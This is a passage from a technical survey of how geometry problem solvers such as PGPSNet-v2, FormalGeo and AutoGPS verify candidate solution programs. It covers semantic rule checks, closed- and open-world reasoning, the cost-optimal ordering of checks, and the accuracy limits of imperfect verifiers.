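Isabelle can confirm only that a proof establishes the theorem as stated. Here the statements came from the seL4 project, which avoids the translation errors that Shen and colleagues found when a language model wrote the formal statements.

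## The semantic check against a knowledge base

Once the executor can solve a step, the semantic check tests whether the step's theorem applies. The semantic rules in PGPSNet-v2's theorem entries cover the size of each number and what it measures in the figure.

### Value rules and role rules

A value rule restricts the numbers themselves. For example, lengths must be positive, and the hypotenuse must be the longest side of a right triangle. A role rule restricts what the numbers measure, so the third operand of Gougu has to be the hypotenuse of the triangle whose legs are the other two. For three of PGPSNet's operators, the conditions amount to this:

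| Operator | Relation | Value rules | Role rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gougu | a² + b² = c² | all three are positive; c is the largest | a and b are the legs of a right triangle; c is the hypotenuse of the same triangle |
| Gcos | the cosine of an angle is the adjacent leg divided by the hypotenuse | both lengths are positive; the leg is shorter than the hypotenuse | the leg and the hypotenuse are sides of one right triangle and meet at the angle |
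| Kite_Area | the area is half the product of the diagonals | all three are positive | the two lengths are the intersecting diagonals of one kite; the area is that of the same kite |

A program can test a value rule using only the numbers the executor has already computed. To test a role rule, it also needs a correct description of the figure.

Value rules are good at catching operands in the wrong order. After the first line of the chord program, the executor has three lengths: N0 = 3, N1 = 2 and V0 = 5. If the network then writes a Gougu step with V1 as the unknown leg, it can choose the known leg and the hypotenuse from these lengths in six ways. The longest-side rule rejects a leg of 5 with a hypotenuse of 3 or 2, and a leg of 3 with a hypotenuse of 2. It accepts the correct choice, a leg of 3 with a hypotenuse of 5, but also a leg of 2 with a hypotenuse of 5 or 3. For any two different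 lengths, the rule accepts one order and rejects the other, so it can detect a swap but not a wrong choice of segment.

A broken value rule can also be a sign that the problem itself is faulty. *AutoGPS* (Ping, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a solver that found a contradiction in a problem about a right triangle. One leg was made up of parts measuring 19 and 27, so its length of 46 exceeded the hypotenuse of 41. A verifier would be right to reject every candidate for such a problem, but no better candidate exists.

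### A wrong step that only a role rule can reject

The line "Gougu N1 V1 V0", which leads to a chord of about 9.17, breaks no value rule. All its lengths are positive, and the hypotenuse of 5 is longer than the legs of 2 and about 4.58. The line would also pass an extra rule that no chord can be longer than the diameter, since the diameter is 10.

A checker has to match the numbers to segments to detect that N1 measures EC, which is not a side of triangle ACD. The clause "EC = 2" gives the match for N1. For V0, the checker has to work out that the first line added the two parts of EA, and that AD has the same length because EA and AD are both radii. It then has to look for a right triangle with EC as a leg and a hypotenuse of length V0. The only right triangle in the figure is ACD, so the search fails and the checker rejects the line.

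The checker must test the three operands together, because each could have a suitable role in some right triangle without all three belonging to the same one. For example, if the figure also had a line from E to D, EC would be a leg of the right triangle ECD, but V0 would still be the length of the hypotenuse of ACD.

It is unclear how much of this checking PGPSNet-v2 does. Its theorem entries include role rules, but a value rule is enough to reject the negative value in the secant problem. Testing roles would also require matching process variables to segments. If the software tests only value rules, "Gougu N1 V1 V0" passes all three checks.

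### Matching premises to known facts

Other solvers avoid much of this work by naming the segments in the step itself. AutoGPS represents a use of the Pythagorean theorem like this:

{triangle ABC, AB ⊥ AC} → AB² + AC² = BC²

The statements on the left are the theorem's premises. The solver can add the equation on the right only if it finds every premise among the known facts. In the chord problem, the right angle is at C, so the theorem gives CA² + CD² = AD². EC cannot replace CA, because the figure has no right triangle with EC as a side.

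The same approach covers additions. In PGPSNet's language, Sum can add any numbers, so no single role rule would fit all its uses. AutoGPS instead has a theorem that if C lies on segment EA, then EA = EC + CA. Spelling out such reasons makes solutions longer. AutoGPS needs an average of 16.7 steps for problems from Geometry3K, while the programs in PGPS9K average 2.43 operators.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *FormalGeo*, explain the matching in more detail. This group, at Shanghai University, is separate from the one behind PGPSNet. FormalGeo has 196 theorems and 88 predicates, which are named properties and relations such as Collinear(BCD). For each geometric relation, the solver keeps a list of the sets of points that satisfy it. To combine two premises, it pairs every entry in one list with every entry in the other and keeps the pairs that agree on the points they share:

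R₁ & R₂ = all pairs (r₁, r₂), with r₁ from R₁ and r₂ from R₂, that have the same point in every shared position

In the chord problem, the list of right angles contains ACD, ACB, ECD and ECB. The list of triangles contains only ACD. ACD is the only match between the lists, so the Pythagorean theorem applies only to that triangle. The lists also include equivalent names. An equilateral triangle ABC, for instance, also appears as BCA and CAB, so a step does not fail just because it lists the corners from a different starting point.

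Some premises are equations. For example, FormalGeo's test for a midpoint, applied to the chord, requires that B, C and D lie on a line and that CB = CD. To test the equation, the solver defines g = CB − CD and tries to show that g = 0. It gathers known equations that share an unknown with the ones it already has, starting with those that add the fewest new unknowns. It stops when it has as many equations as unknowns or finds no more to add. Solving equations takes most of the solver's time, so the solver tests the geometric premises before the equations.

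### The description of the figure

Many facts that a theorem needs are only implicit in a description. The clause "BD ⊥ EA on C" doesn't mention CA or CD, so a solver that searched for the exact text "CA ⊥ CD" would not find it. AutoGPS adds such facts in a validation stage before the solver starts. Given that PH is perpendicular to AB and that H lies on AB, it adds that PH is perpendicular to AH and BH. It also flags contradictions, such as a triangle whose three corners lie on one line.

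Ping and colleagues gave the solver correct descriptions of the Geometry3K problems, and it answered 94.5% of them with this stage but only 55.4% without it. They did not test the stage's two functions separately, so the gain from adding facts alone is unknown. A role check that compared steps with the literal description would probably reject many correct steps for the same reason.

Mistakes in the description also reduce accuracy. When GPT-4o helped to write the descriptions, AutoGPS's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 75.4%. In another test, three experts examined solutions to 100 problems that AutoGPS and three multimodal language models had all answered correctly. They found the reasoning valid throughout in 99 of AutoGPS's solutions, compared with 67 to 71 for the language models. A small error in the description caused the one flawed AutoGPS solution. Every system could solve these problems,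 so the error rate may be higher on harder ones.

A program can check some parts of a description against the diagram. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Pi-GPS*, use a language model to fill in details that the problem text leaves vague, such as which rectangle it refers to. Their verifier then runs three tests:

- Every point, line and circle in the description must exist in the diagram.
- The corners of a shape must form a closed loop in the right order. A pentagon ABDEC, for example, must not appear as ABCDE.
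- The coordinates of the corners must fit the named shape.

If a test fails, the language model tries again. But none of these tests checks the labels on the lengths. If the description of the chord problem swapped the labels, giving CA = 2 and EC = 3, it would still pass, and a role check would then accept the wrong number as the leg of triangle ACD.

Some ways of scoring descriptions also miss this kind of error. *Hilbert-Geo* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) extends FormalGeo's approach to solid geometry, with 120 predicates and 220 theorems. It measures how closely a model's description matches one that experts wrote, but first replaces all point names with the same placeholder. The statements "CA = 3" and "EC = 3" then become identical, so the wrong one gets full marks.

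### Whether an absent fact is false or unknown

No description lists everything that is true of a figure, so a checker needs a rule for facts it can't find. It can treat a missing fact as false (the closed-world assumption) or as unknown (the open-world assumption).

FormalGeo uses the closed-world reading for negation:

NOT R = E − R

R is the list of known cases of a relation, and E contains every arrangement of the figure's points that could fit the relation. If Collinear(BCD) is missing from R, the solver treats B, C and D as not collinear.

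The effect of a missing fact depends on whether the premise is positive or negative. If a theorem needs B, C and D to be collinear and that fact is missing, the solver can't use the theorem. The result is a false rejection or an unsolved problem, but not a false conclusion. If a theorem needs a fact *not* to hold, a gap in the description can make the premise appear true.

A theorem in the supplement to *Hilbert-Geo* shows how this could happen. A line AB is parallel to a plane U if AB is parallel to a line CD in U and AB does not lie in U. The theorem expresses the last condition as a negated predicate. Suppose AB does lie in U but the description omits this. If Hilbert-Geo handles negation as FormalGeo does, it will conclude that AB is parallel to a plane that contains it. The result can also depend on timing, since the solver might derive the missing fact only after it has used the theorem.

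The choice also matters for a verifier. The table shows how a role check would treat the correct and wrong lines of the chord program. It assumes that the description does not directly state that AD = EA. The checker may or may not have a rule that all radii of a circle are equal.

| Second line | Closed world, no radius rule | Closed world, with radius rule | Open world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gougu N0 V1 V0 (correct) | rejected | accepted | accepted |
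| Gougu N1 V1 V0 (wrong) | rejected | rejected | accepted unless the checker can disprove it |

An open-world checker rejects a step only if it can prove that a condition fails. Rejecting "Gougu N1 N0 V0" is easy because EC and CA lie on one line and can't be the legs of a triangle. Rejecting "Gougu N1 V1 V0" is much harder. No line joins E and D in the figure, but the checker can't rule out triangle ECD for that reason alone. It would have to show that ED is not 5 units long, and the simplest way is to find CD first, which is what the correct step does.

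A closed-world check is safer against wrong steps, but only if the facts and rules are nearly complete. The choice between a closed-world and an open-world check also arises when a checker compares prose with a knowledge graph, a database of facts that is usually far less complete than the description of a small figure.

### Errors and gaps in the knowledge base

People write the theorem entries by hand and can make mistakes. Xu and colleagues state that, in theory, their system makes no errors of reasoning or calculation. This is true only if every entry is correct, and at least one of the entries they print seems to lack a condition. It concludes that a line AD is perpendicular to a plane U if:

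- AD is perpendicular to BD and to CD;
- B, C and D lie in U;
- AD does not lie in U.

The theorem requires BD and CD to be different lines, but the premises allow B, D and C to lie on one line. For example, a pole standing at D on a straight line painted on a floor can lean to one side of the line and still be at right angles to it. The pole then satisfies all the premises, but it is not perpendicular to the floor. The software may exclude this case elsewhere, since a predicate's definition can include validity checks. If it doesn't, the rule can produce a false acceptance.

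A rule can also be too strict. Kite_Area requires two intersecting diagonals, but the formula also works for a dart, a kite with one corner pushed inwards. A dart with corners at (0, 3), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) has two diagonals of length 2 that don't meet, and its area is 2, half their product. A checker that enforced this condition would reject a correct calculation, although darts are probably rare in school problems.

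Even a correct rule can cause a false rejection if the solution relies on lines that the figure does not show. The chord problem has another solution that uses the geometric mean theorem:

| Step | Equation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sum N0 N1 V0 | 3 + 2 = V0 | V0 = 5 |
| Sum N0 V0 V1 | 3 + 5 = V1 | V1 = 8 |
| Geo_Mean N1 V1 V2 | 2 × 8 = V2² | V2 = 4 |
| Multiple V2 C2 V3 | 4 × 2 = V3 | V3 = 8 |
| Get V3 | | 8 |

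This step is valid because extending EA to a full diameter and joining D to both ends gives a triangle with a right angle at D and DC as its altitude. But the figure doesn't label the far end of the diameter or include the two new lines. A checker that matches premises only against the given figure would find no such triangle and reject the step, while a check on values alone would accept it. Xu and colleagues mention problems that need extra lines as a weakness of existing methods.

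It is hard to measure how often a library lacks a theorem, because a solver can also fail by running out of time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested several ways of searching for solutions to FormalGeo's 6,981 problems, with a limit of 600 seconds for each problem:

| Search method | Solved | Ended without an answer | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from the given facts, random order | 39.7% | 9.1% | 51.2% |
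| Backward from the goal, depth first | 33.7% | 2.4% | 63.8% |

The 2.4% failure rate in the paper's abstract excludes all timeouts. Possible causes of the remaining failures include software bugs, timeouts on single equations and missing trigonometry theorems. Missing theorems are unlikely to explain many of them, because the solver had already verified a human-written solution to every problem in the collection. The library is therefore sufficient for these problems, although the researchers selected them. A verifier also has an easier task than a solver, because it only tests the theorem a candidate proposes and doesn't have to search for one.

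Hilbert-Geo's results do less to rule out gaps in its theorem library. With correct descriptions, it solved 78.7% of 1,908 solid geometry problems. With descriptions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, it solved 77.3%, so errors in the descriptions account for few of the failures. Xu and colleagues also removed the usual 300-second limit for 103 problems that tended to time out, and the system solved 87% of them. They present this as support for the library's completeness. But the system failed on about 400 problems even with correct descriptions, so the test covers at most about a quarter of the failures. The rest may include timeouts, faulty problems, and problems that need theorems the library doesn't have.

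AutoGPS comes closest to full coverage. It answered 94.5% of the Geometry3K problems when given correct descriptions, so missing theorems can account for at most the other 5.5%. An older solver, Inter-GPS, scored 78.3% on a multiple-choice version of the test. Ping and colleagues attribute the difference to a larger set of theorems and a better reasoning algorithm, but did not measure the two effects separately. They also report that their formal language can't express some figures, such as three circles that touch one another. A new theorem about such figures would not help unless the language could also express its premises.

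Adding a theorem is easier in some systems than in others. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues point out that adding a rule to program languages such as the one used for PGPS9K requires changing the solver's code. FormalGeo instead reads its predicates and theorems from separate definitions, and some newer systems extend their libraries while solving problems. None of these methods ensures that a new entry is correct. In a proof assistant such as Isabelle, a user normally has to prove a theorem before applying it. An attempt to prove Hilbert-Geo's rule about perpendicular lines there would fail in the case where B, C and D lie on one line.

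## The order of the checks and early termination

PGPSNet-v2 runs the form, executability and semantic checks in that order on each step and drops a candidate at its first failure. The order usually doesn't change which candidates pass, but it affects how much computation the verifier needs and what it can report about a faulty candidate.

### Algorithm 1

Zhang and colleagues present the procedure as pseudocode under the name Algorithm 1. It has two loops, one inside the other. The outer loop takes the candidates one at a time, and the inner loop takes the steps of the current candidate. For each step, the inner loop:

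1. looks up the operator in the knowledge base;
2. compares the operands with the theorem entry (the form check);
3. calculates the step from the entry's formula (the executability check);
4. tests the entry's semantic rules (the semantic check).

A failure at any of these four points triggers a "break" command that exits the inner loop, so the verifier abandons the candidate and the outer loop moves on to the next one. A fifth break exits the outer loop and ends the search as soon as a candidate passes every check on every step.

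Suppose that beam search returns ten candidates for the chord problem, and that these four have the highest confidence:

| Rank | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum N0 N1 V0, Gougu N0 V1, Multiple V1 C2 V2, Get V2 | fails the form check at step 2, because Gougu has only two operands |
| 2 | Sum N0 N1 V0, Gougu N0 V1 V0, Get V2 | fails the executability check at step 3, because V2 has no value |
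| 3 | Sum V0 N0 N1, Gougu V0 N0 V1, Multiple V1 C2 V2, Get V2 | fails the semantic check at step 2, because V0 is −1 and a leg can't have a negative length |
| 4 | Sum N0 N1 V0, Gougu N0 V1 V0, Multiple V1 C2 V2, Get V2 | passes |

The verifier returns the fourth program and never checks the remaining six. That program is the survivor with the highest confidence only because beam search ranks its output by confidence. The pseudocode does not cover the case where no candidate survives.

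The inner loop completes all three checks on one step before starting the next. The first candidate's missing operand is visible without any calculation, but the verifier finds it only after solving the sum in step 1 and testing its semantic rules. Running the form check on the whole program first would find the error sooner. The executability check can't move ahead in the same way, because each step may need values from earlier steps.

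Taken literally, the pseudocode also rejects any step that the executor can't solve immediately, even if the next step supplies the missing equation. That would rule out the program that finds the two pieces of a hypotenuse from their sum and their product, so the software may accept some steps that the pseudocode rejects.

A break always takes effect, but a language model that checks an answer itself may not act on the result. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested models on problems with true-or-false constraints. When shown a proposed answer that they had correctly rejected in a separate test, the models still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time.

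### Whether the failures are nested

Zhang and colleagues describe the three levels as "Form ⊂ Calculability ⊂ Semantic", where ⊂ means "is contained in". They explain that this refers to failures, since a step with the wrong form can't be calculated, and a step that can't be calculated also has a semantic problem. For steps that pass, the containment is reversed, because every step that passes the semantic check must already have passed the other two.

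The claim about form holds for a step like "Gougu N0 V1", which has no complete equation to solve. But it depends on how strict the executor is. "Gougu N0 V1 V0 N1" has one operand too many, yet an executor that ignored the extra operand would still get the correct half-chord of 4. Similarly, a step with a mismatched theorem name fails the look-up even though its calculation is routine.

The claim about executability has clearer exceptions. A valid step can time out, and a correct "Gougu N0 V1 V0" has no unique solution if the chord program omits its first line. "Get x" applies no theorem, so if x has no value, the step fails without violating any geometric condition.

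The inclusion therefore holds partly by convention. Algorithm 1 skips the semantic check after an executability failure, so its results can never contradict the inclusion. Running the semantic check alone would be a better test, but Zhang and colleagues' experiments only add it to the other two checks.

There is evidence from outside geometry that an answer can fail a check of form and still be correct. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compares two ways of grading 400 answers to mathematics problems. One is a strict sequence of programs that extracts the final answer, parses it and tests by algebra whether it equals the reference. The other is a language model with eight billion parameters. They disagreed on 59 answers, all of which the language model accepted and the programs did not. The paper concludes that the programs reject some correct answers and the language model accepts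 some wrong ones, so some of those 59 answers were right but the programs could not confirm them.

### How much early termination saves

Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the costs of the form, executability and semantic checks, and let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the share that each check rejects of the steps that reach it. Every step goes through the form check, but only a share of 1 − r₁ goes on to the executor. The expected cost of checking a step is therefore

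c₁ + (1 − r₁)c₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)c₃

Suppose three checks run in order and use 1, 20 and 200 units of compute per step. If they reject 20%, 25% and 30% of the steps that reach them, the expected compute per step is 1 + 16 + 120 = 137 units. Without early termination, every step would use 221 units, so stopping early saves 38%. If the checks reject only 2%, 5% and 5%, the expected compute is about 207 units and the saving is just 6%. The semantic check, which runs last, uses most of the compute, so the saving depends on how many steps the first two checks reject.

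The semantic check's own rejection rate, r₃, does not appear in the formula because no other check follows it within the step. It does affect the cost of a whole candidate, since a rejected step spares the verifier all the later ones. The table extends the example to programs of four steps and lists of ten candidates, assuming that every step has the same independent chance of failing:

| Expected cost | High rejection rates | Low rejection rates | Every check on everything |
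|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 137 | 207 | 221 |
| One candidate with four steps | 229 | 695 | 884 |
| Ten candidates, stopping at the first survivor | 1,993 | 1,135 | 8,840 |

With high rejection rates, each candidate takes little work to check, but only 3% survive, so the verifier examines an average of 8.7 candidates. With low rates, 61% survive and the average is 1.6. The low rates are probably closer to those of a trained solver, since PGPSNet answers about 60% of problems correctly without a verifier. For such a solver, most of the saved work comes from stopping at the first survivor rather than at the first failed check.

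A cost ratio of 200 to 1 is realistic when the last check is a language model. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for detecting faulty citations, finds that language models cost about a hundred times as much as rule-based tools, which run locally for a fraction of a cent per citation. *Sherlock* (2025) reports that adding one verifier to a system of language models can multiply the cost by up to 53.2 and the response time by up to 28.9.

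In PGPSNet-v2, all three checks are ordinary programs. Zhang and colleagues state that the checks become more complex from form to semantic, but they give no timings. The semantic check could be the faster of the last two, because comparing a leg with a hypotenuse takes less work than solving a nonlinear equation. A semantic check that also searched the figure for the right triangle would take longer.

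Some of the executor's work would be needed even without verification, because the system gets its answer by executing the program it selects.

### Which check should come first

The cost formula comes from factory inspection. According to Grieshop's *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model* (1972), Price published it in 1959 for items that must pass a series of tests and leave the line at the first failure. Price proposed comparing the cost of every possible order, of which there are more than 3.6 million for ten tests.

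Mitten then proved a much simpler rule, which orders the tests by the ratio of cost to rejection rate, lowest first. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) notes that Boothroyd (1960) and Kadane (1969) reached the same rule independently.

The proof compares two neighbouring tests, A and B, with costs a and b and rejection rates p and q. The expected cost of the pair is

a + (1 − p)b if A comes first, and b + (1 − q)a if B comes first.

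A should come first if its total is lower, which simplifies to qa < pb, or

a/p < b/q

Swapping A and B does not affect any other test, because the share of items that passes both is (1 − p)(1 − q) in either order. Any order that breaks the rule has two neighbouring tests in the wrong order, and swapping them reduces the total work. Repeating such swaps leads to the order given by the rule.

In the example with high rejection rates, the ratios for form, executability and semantics are 5, 80 and 667. With low rejection rates, they are 50, 400 and 4,000. PGPSNet-v2's order requires the least computation in both cases.

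The rule can give a different order if malformed steps are very rare, for instance because a grammar mask prevents them. If the form check takes 1 unit and rejects one step in a thousand, its ratio is 1,000, and the rule puts an executor with a ratio of 400 ahead of it. But the form check still has to come first, because the executor can't build an equation without a theorem entry and a full set of operands. With form first, the two checks together take 20.98 units, only slightly more than the 20.95 they would take if the executor could go first.

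Some semantic rules, such as the rule that a length must be positive, can't apply to an unknown until the executor has solved for it. Other rules could run earlier. In "Gougu V0 V1 N0", the known leg of 5 is already longer than the hypotenuse of 3, so a program could reject the line before solving for V1. Rules about which segments form a right triangle need no solved values, and FormalGeo's solver tests such premises before its equations.

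Requirements of this kind can make the best order hard to find. *Sequential testing problem*, a review by Ünlüyurt (2025), reports that the problem is NP-complete when any test may depend on any others, so no known method solves every large case quickly. An efficient method exists if each test has at most one immediate prerequisite. With only three checks, all six orders are easy to compare.

The ratio rule also assumes that the checks reject steps independently. Suppose that out of 100 steps, the executability check would reject 10 and the semantic check 12, with 8 steps rejected by both. If the semantic check runs second, it rejects only 4 of the 90 steps that reach it, or about 4% instead of 12%. The cost formula still works because it uses the share of steps that reach each check, but rejection rates measured in one order don't apply to another. When tests depend on each other in arbitrary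 ways, finding the lowest-cost order is again NP-complete, although Ünlüyurt describes a fast method that finds an order with at most four times the minimum cost.

Assuming independence can also make a long series of checks seem far more reliable than it is. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models a verifier that, on average, accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If its verdicts were independent, passing five times in a row would multiply the odds that an answer is right by about 54. But in the model, the verifier accepts some wrong answers nearly every time and repeatedly rejects some right ones. With the paper's example settings, five passes multiply the odds by only about 3.7, and a sixth lowers them slightly. Repeating one of PGPSNet-v2's checks would normally add nothing, because a deterministic program gives the same verdict each time.

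### Same survivors, different diagnosis

A candidate survives only if it passes every check on every step. If each check always gives the same verdict on the same step, the order of the checks can't change which candidates survive. The order could matter if the whole verification had a time limit, because a slow check that ran early could use up the time needed for later candidates.

The order of the checks changes which failure the verifier reports. For example, an executor that accepts only real numbers reports "Gougu V0 V1 N0" as unsolvable. If a check that compares the leg with the hypotenuse ran first, the report would be more useful because it would identify the swapped operands.

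*PYTHALAB-MERA* (2026) describes a code-writing system that measures progress by the check at which the code fails. The system checks syntax first, then undefined names, agreement with the specification, imports, whether the code runs, and finally its behaviour. Code that fails only the last check is closer to working than code with a syntax error. An optional language model can then reject code that passed every check, but it can't approve code that failed one.

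The order also affects how much credit each check receives in an experiment. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes a question-answering system that applies simple programmed checks before it calls a language model as a judge. In a pilot study of 47 runs, the programmed checks produced eight of the nine corrections. But the judge saw only what those checks had passed, and it might have caught some of the same mistakes if it had run first. The gains that Zhang and colleagues report for each check also depend on the order, since the semantic check gets no credit for a wrong candidate that the executor has already rejected.

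### When the system can't afford to check everything

Many systems generate more steps than they can practically verify. In Qu's system for competition mathematics, the verifier is a neural network trained to judge steps. Running it takes a lot of compute, so the system is designed to call it as rarely as possible. After the deterministic tests remove invalid steps, the system ranks the rest by a score that takes less compute, and the verifier examines only the top-ranked steps. The score combines an estimate of how close a step brings the solution to its goal with a learned prediction of whether the verifier will accept the step.

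The number of steps sent to the verifier varies from point to point in the solution. Qu uses the spread of the scores to measure uncertainty, so a wider spread leads to more verifier calls. This choice is questionable because the paper also argues that extra calls are most useful when many steps have similar scores.

Qu tested the system on 500 problems from the MATH collection:

| Configuration | Verifier calls per problem | Accuracy |
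|---|---|---|
| Verify every step | 64.0 | 45.0% |
| Add the deterministic tests | 58.0 | 47.6% |
| Add ranking by estimated distance to the goal | 54.0 | 51.8% |
| Full system | 44.8 | 55.2% |

The paper's abstract gives a 44% reduction in verifier calls, but the results show a drop from 64 to 44.8, a 30% reduction. A conventional beam search used 64 calls and reached 51.8% accuracy, so the full system was more accurate and used fewer calls.

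The deterministic tests alone removed about 9% of the calls, so they are worth running if testing a step takes less than about 9% of the compute of a verifier call, which is likely for a parser and a few comparisons. But they account for less than a third of the total reduction in calls and about a quarter of the gain in accuracy.

Qu credits the last improvement, from 54 calls to 44.8, to varying the number of calls. But the full system also adds the learned prediction to the ranking, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

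Here, order can affect which steps are accepted. The ranking can't approve a step, but a correct step that ranks too low never reaches the verifier and is in effect rejected. PGPSNet-v2 would also miss the correct program for the chord problem above if it had time to verify only its three most confident candidates, because the correct program is fourth.

### When a cheap check can also accept

A test of a necessary condition can justify rejecting an answer but not accepting it. Kawada and Kellis give the example of 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. The last digit must be 7, so checking it rejects 138 but passes 137, which is also wrong. PGPSNet-v2's checks are limited in the same way.

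A score that takes few resources to compute can be more useful if it estimates the probability that an answer is right. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, study systems that combine such a score, which they call weak verification, with a more resource-intensive check that they treat as the final authority. The system can accept or reject an answer on the score alone, or run the more intensive check.

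They prove that the best policy has two thresholds, provided that the score is calibrated, meaning that of all answers with a score of 0.7, 70% are right. Let the expensive check cost 1 unit, and let A be the penalty for accepting a wrong answer and B the penalty for rejecting a right one. For an answer with score w, the expected costs are:

- 1 for the expensive check;
- A(1 − w) for accepting without it;
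- Bw for rejecting without it.

The best choice is the one with the lowest expected loss. Suppose the penalty is A = 10 for accepting a wrong answer and B = 5 for rejecting a correct one, and running the check counts as a loss of 1. If the score w is the probability that the answer is correct, accepting has a lower expected loss than checking when w is above 0.9, and rejecting does when w is below 0.2. Only answers with scores between these values need the check. If the penalties for mistakes are small enough, this middle range disappears and the system never uses the check.

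Calibration alone does not make a score useful. If half of all answers are right, a score that is always 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Early termination saves computation when scores are close to 0 or 1.

Real scores are often poorly calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm that does not assume calibration. As it runs, it adjusts the thresholds to keep two error rates near chosen targets: the share of wrong answers it accepts and the share of right answers it rejects. If the target for accepting wrong answers is 15%, each wrong answer that scores above the acceptance threshold raises the threshold by 0.85 of a fixed step, and each one that scores below lowers it by 0.15 of that step. These movements balance when 15% of wrong answers score above the threshold.

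The algorithm can learn only from answers that go through the resource-intensive check. It also sends a small random sample of the clear cases there, because otherwise it might keep accepting wrong answers undetected. It gives the results from this sample extra weight to account for the clear cases it did not send.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on small Sudoku puzzles, where a language model proposes one digit at a time and a single wrong digit can make the puzzle impossible:

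| Method | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Error targets of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Error targets of 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Error targets of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Error targets of 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Cheap score only | 33.6% | 0 |

With error targets of 1%, the algorithm used 46% fewer resource-intensive checks and solved almost as many puzzles. The reduction was smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where scores from the lighter checks were less decisive. The algorithm reached 60% accuracy on these problems with 2 resource-intensive checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8.

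The error guarantee is an average over all answers, so the algorithm could meet its target overall while accepting far too many wrong answers to one kind of problem. PGPSNet-v2 would face the same risk if it used the network's confidence in this way and skipped the semantic check for the programs with the highest confidence. For instance, the network might assign very high confidence to "Gougu N0 V1 V0" even when a different order of clauses had made that line wrong.

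A single cheap score may also work well on some subjects and badly on others. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the method to several cheap verifiers, each with its own cost and pair of thresholds. For each answer, the algorithm picks one verifier at random, favouring those that have been cheap and have agreed with the expensive check. In tests on mathematics, logic and factual questions, it was more accurate and cost less than Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm with either of the two available verifiers.

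## Choosing among the solutions that survive

PGPSNet-v2 returns the most confident surviving candidate, which is the first one its algorithm reaches if the candidates are sorted by confidence. If no candidate survives, the algorithm returns an unassigned variable, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain what their software does in that case. It could decline to answer, return its most confident candidate despite the failed check, or try to repair a candidate.

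### Wrong survivors at the top of the list

For the smallest of their three networks, Zhang and colleagues report how often the first choice is right and how often a right answer is among the top three. On the 1,000 test problems of PGPS9K, the figures are:

| | First choice right | Right answer in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Without the verifier | 59.7% | 80.1% |
| With the verifier | 63.4% | 81.2% |

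A right answer ranked second or third behind a wrong one on 204 problems without the verifier and on 178 with it. The top-three figure changes when the verifier runs, so the ranking with the verifier presumably includes only solutions that passed verification. If so, on each of those 178 problems a wrong program passed every check on every step and outranked a right one.

The gain of 3.7 points is less than a fifth of the 20.4 points that a perfect choice among the top three would have added. A larger network helps, but even with the verifier, the largest one has a gap of 13.5 points (69.4% against 82.9%).

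The gain also depends on what the verifier replaces. The full verifier scores less than a point above the 62.7% that Zhang and colleagues reported for the 2023 PGPSNet, which already skipped programs that wouldn't execute. The comparison is inexact because the two networks are not identical.

### The share of survivors that are right

Suppose that a share a of the candidates for a problem is right. Let t be the share of right candidates that pass the checks, and f the share of wrong ones that pass. Right survivors then make up a·t of all candidates, and wrong survivors make up (1 − a)·f, so the share of survivors that are right is

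a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f)

Zhang and colleagues don't report t or f. With t = 0.98 and f = 0.7 as an illustration, 100 candidates give these results:

| | Easier problem (a = 0.6) | Harder problem (a = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Right candidates | 60 | 5 |
| Right survivors | 58.8 | 4.9 |
| Wrong survivors | 28 | 66.5 |
| Share of survivors that are right | 68% | 7% |

The same checks leave a fairly trustworthy list of candidates for one problem and a nearly worthless list for the other. On every problem, they multiply the ratio of right to wrong candidates by t/f, which is 1.4 here. Accepting every right candidate would raise that factor only to 1.43. For half the surviving candidates on the harder problem to be right, the factor would have to be 19, which means cutting f from 0.7 to about 0.05.

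Generating more candidates doesn't change the share, because twice as many candidates produce twice as many survivors of both kinds. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that draws N independent candidates and picks a survivor at random:

P(right answer) = (share of survivors that are right) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here s = a·t + (1 − a)·f, the chance that a single candidate survives, so the last factor is the chance that at least one of the N does. For the harder problem, s is 0.714:

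| Candidates | A right candidate exists | The system returns a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 40% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 99% | 6.9% |

By the hundredth candidate, the network has almost certainly solved the problem, and the system still answers wrongly 93% of the time.

PGPSNet-v2 differs from this model because it picks by confidence and its candidates aren't independent. Iyengar derives a separate formula for choosing the highest-scoring candidate. With many candidates, accuracy depends on the share of right answers among those with the very highest scores, which can be higher or lower than the average share. If confidence is informative, picking by confidence can do better than 7%. But a longer list would still add little, because candidates 11 to 20 matter only when the first ten all fail, apart from the occasional program that a narrower beam would have dropped early.

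### The limits of resampling

The argument that imperfect checks limit the accuracy repeated attempts can reach goes back to Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They studied short programming tasks from two collections, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the tests that come with each task as the verifier, and a much larger set of hidden tests to judge whether a program was really correct. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those written by weaker models were more likely to fail the hidden ones. For some models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of attempts would let them match GPT-4o.

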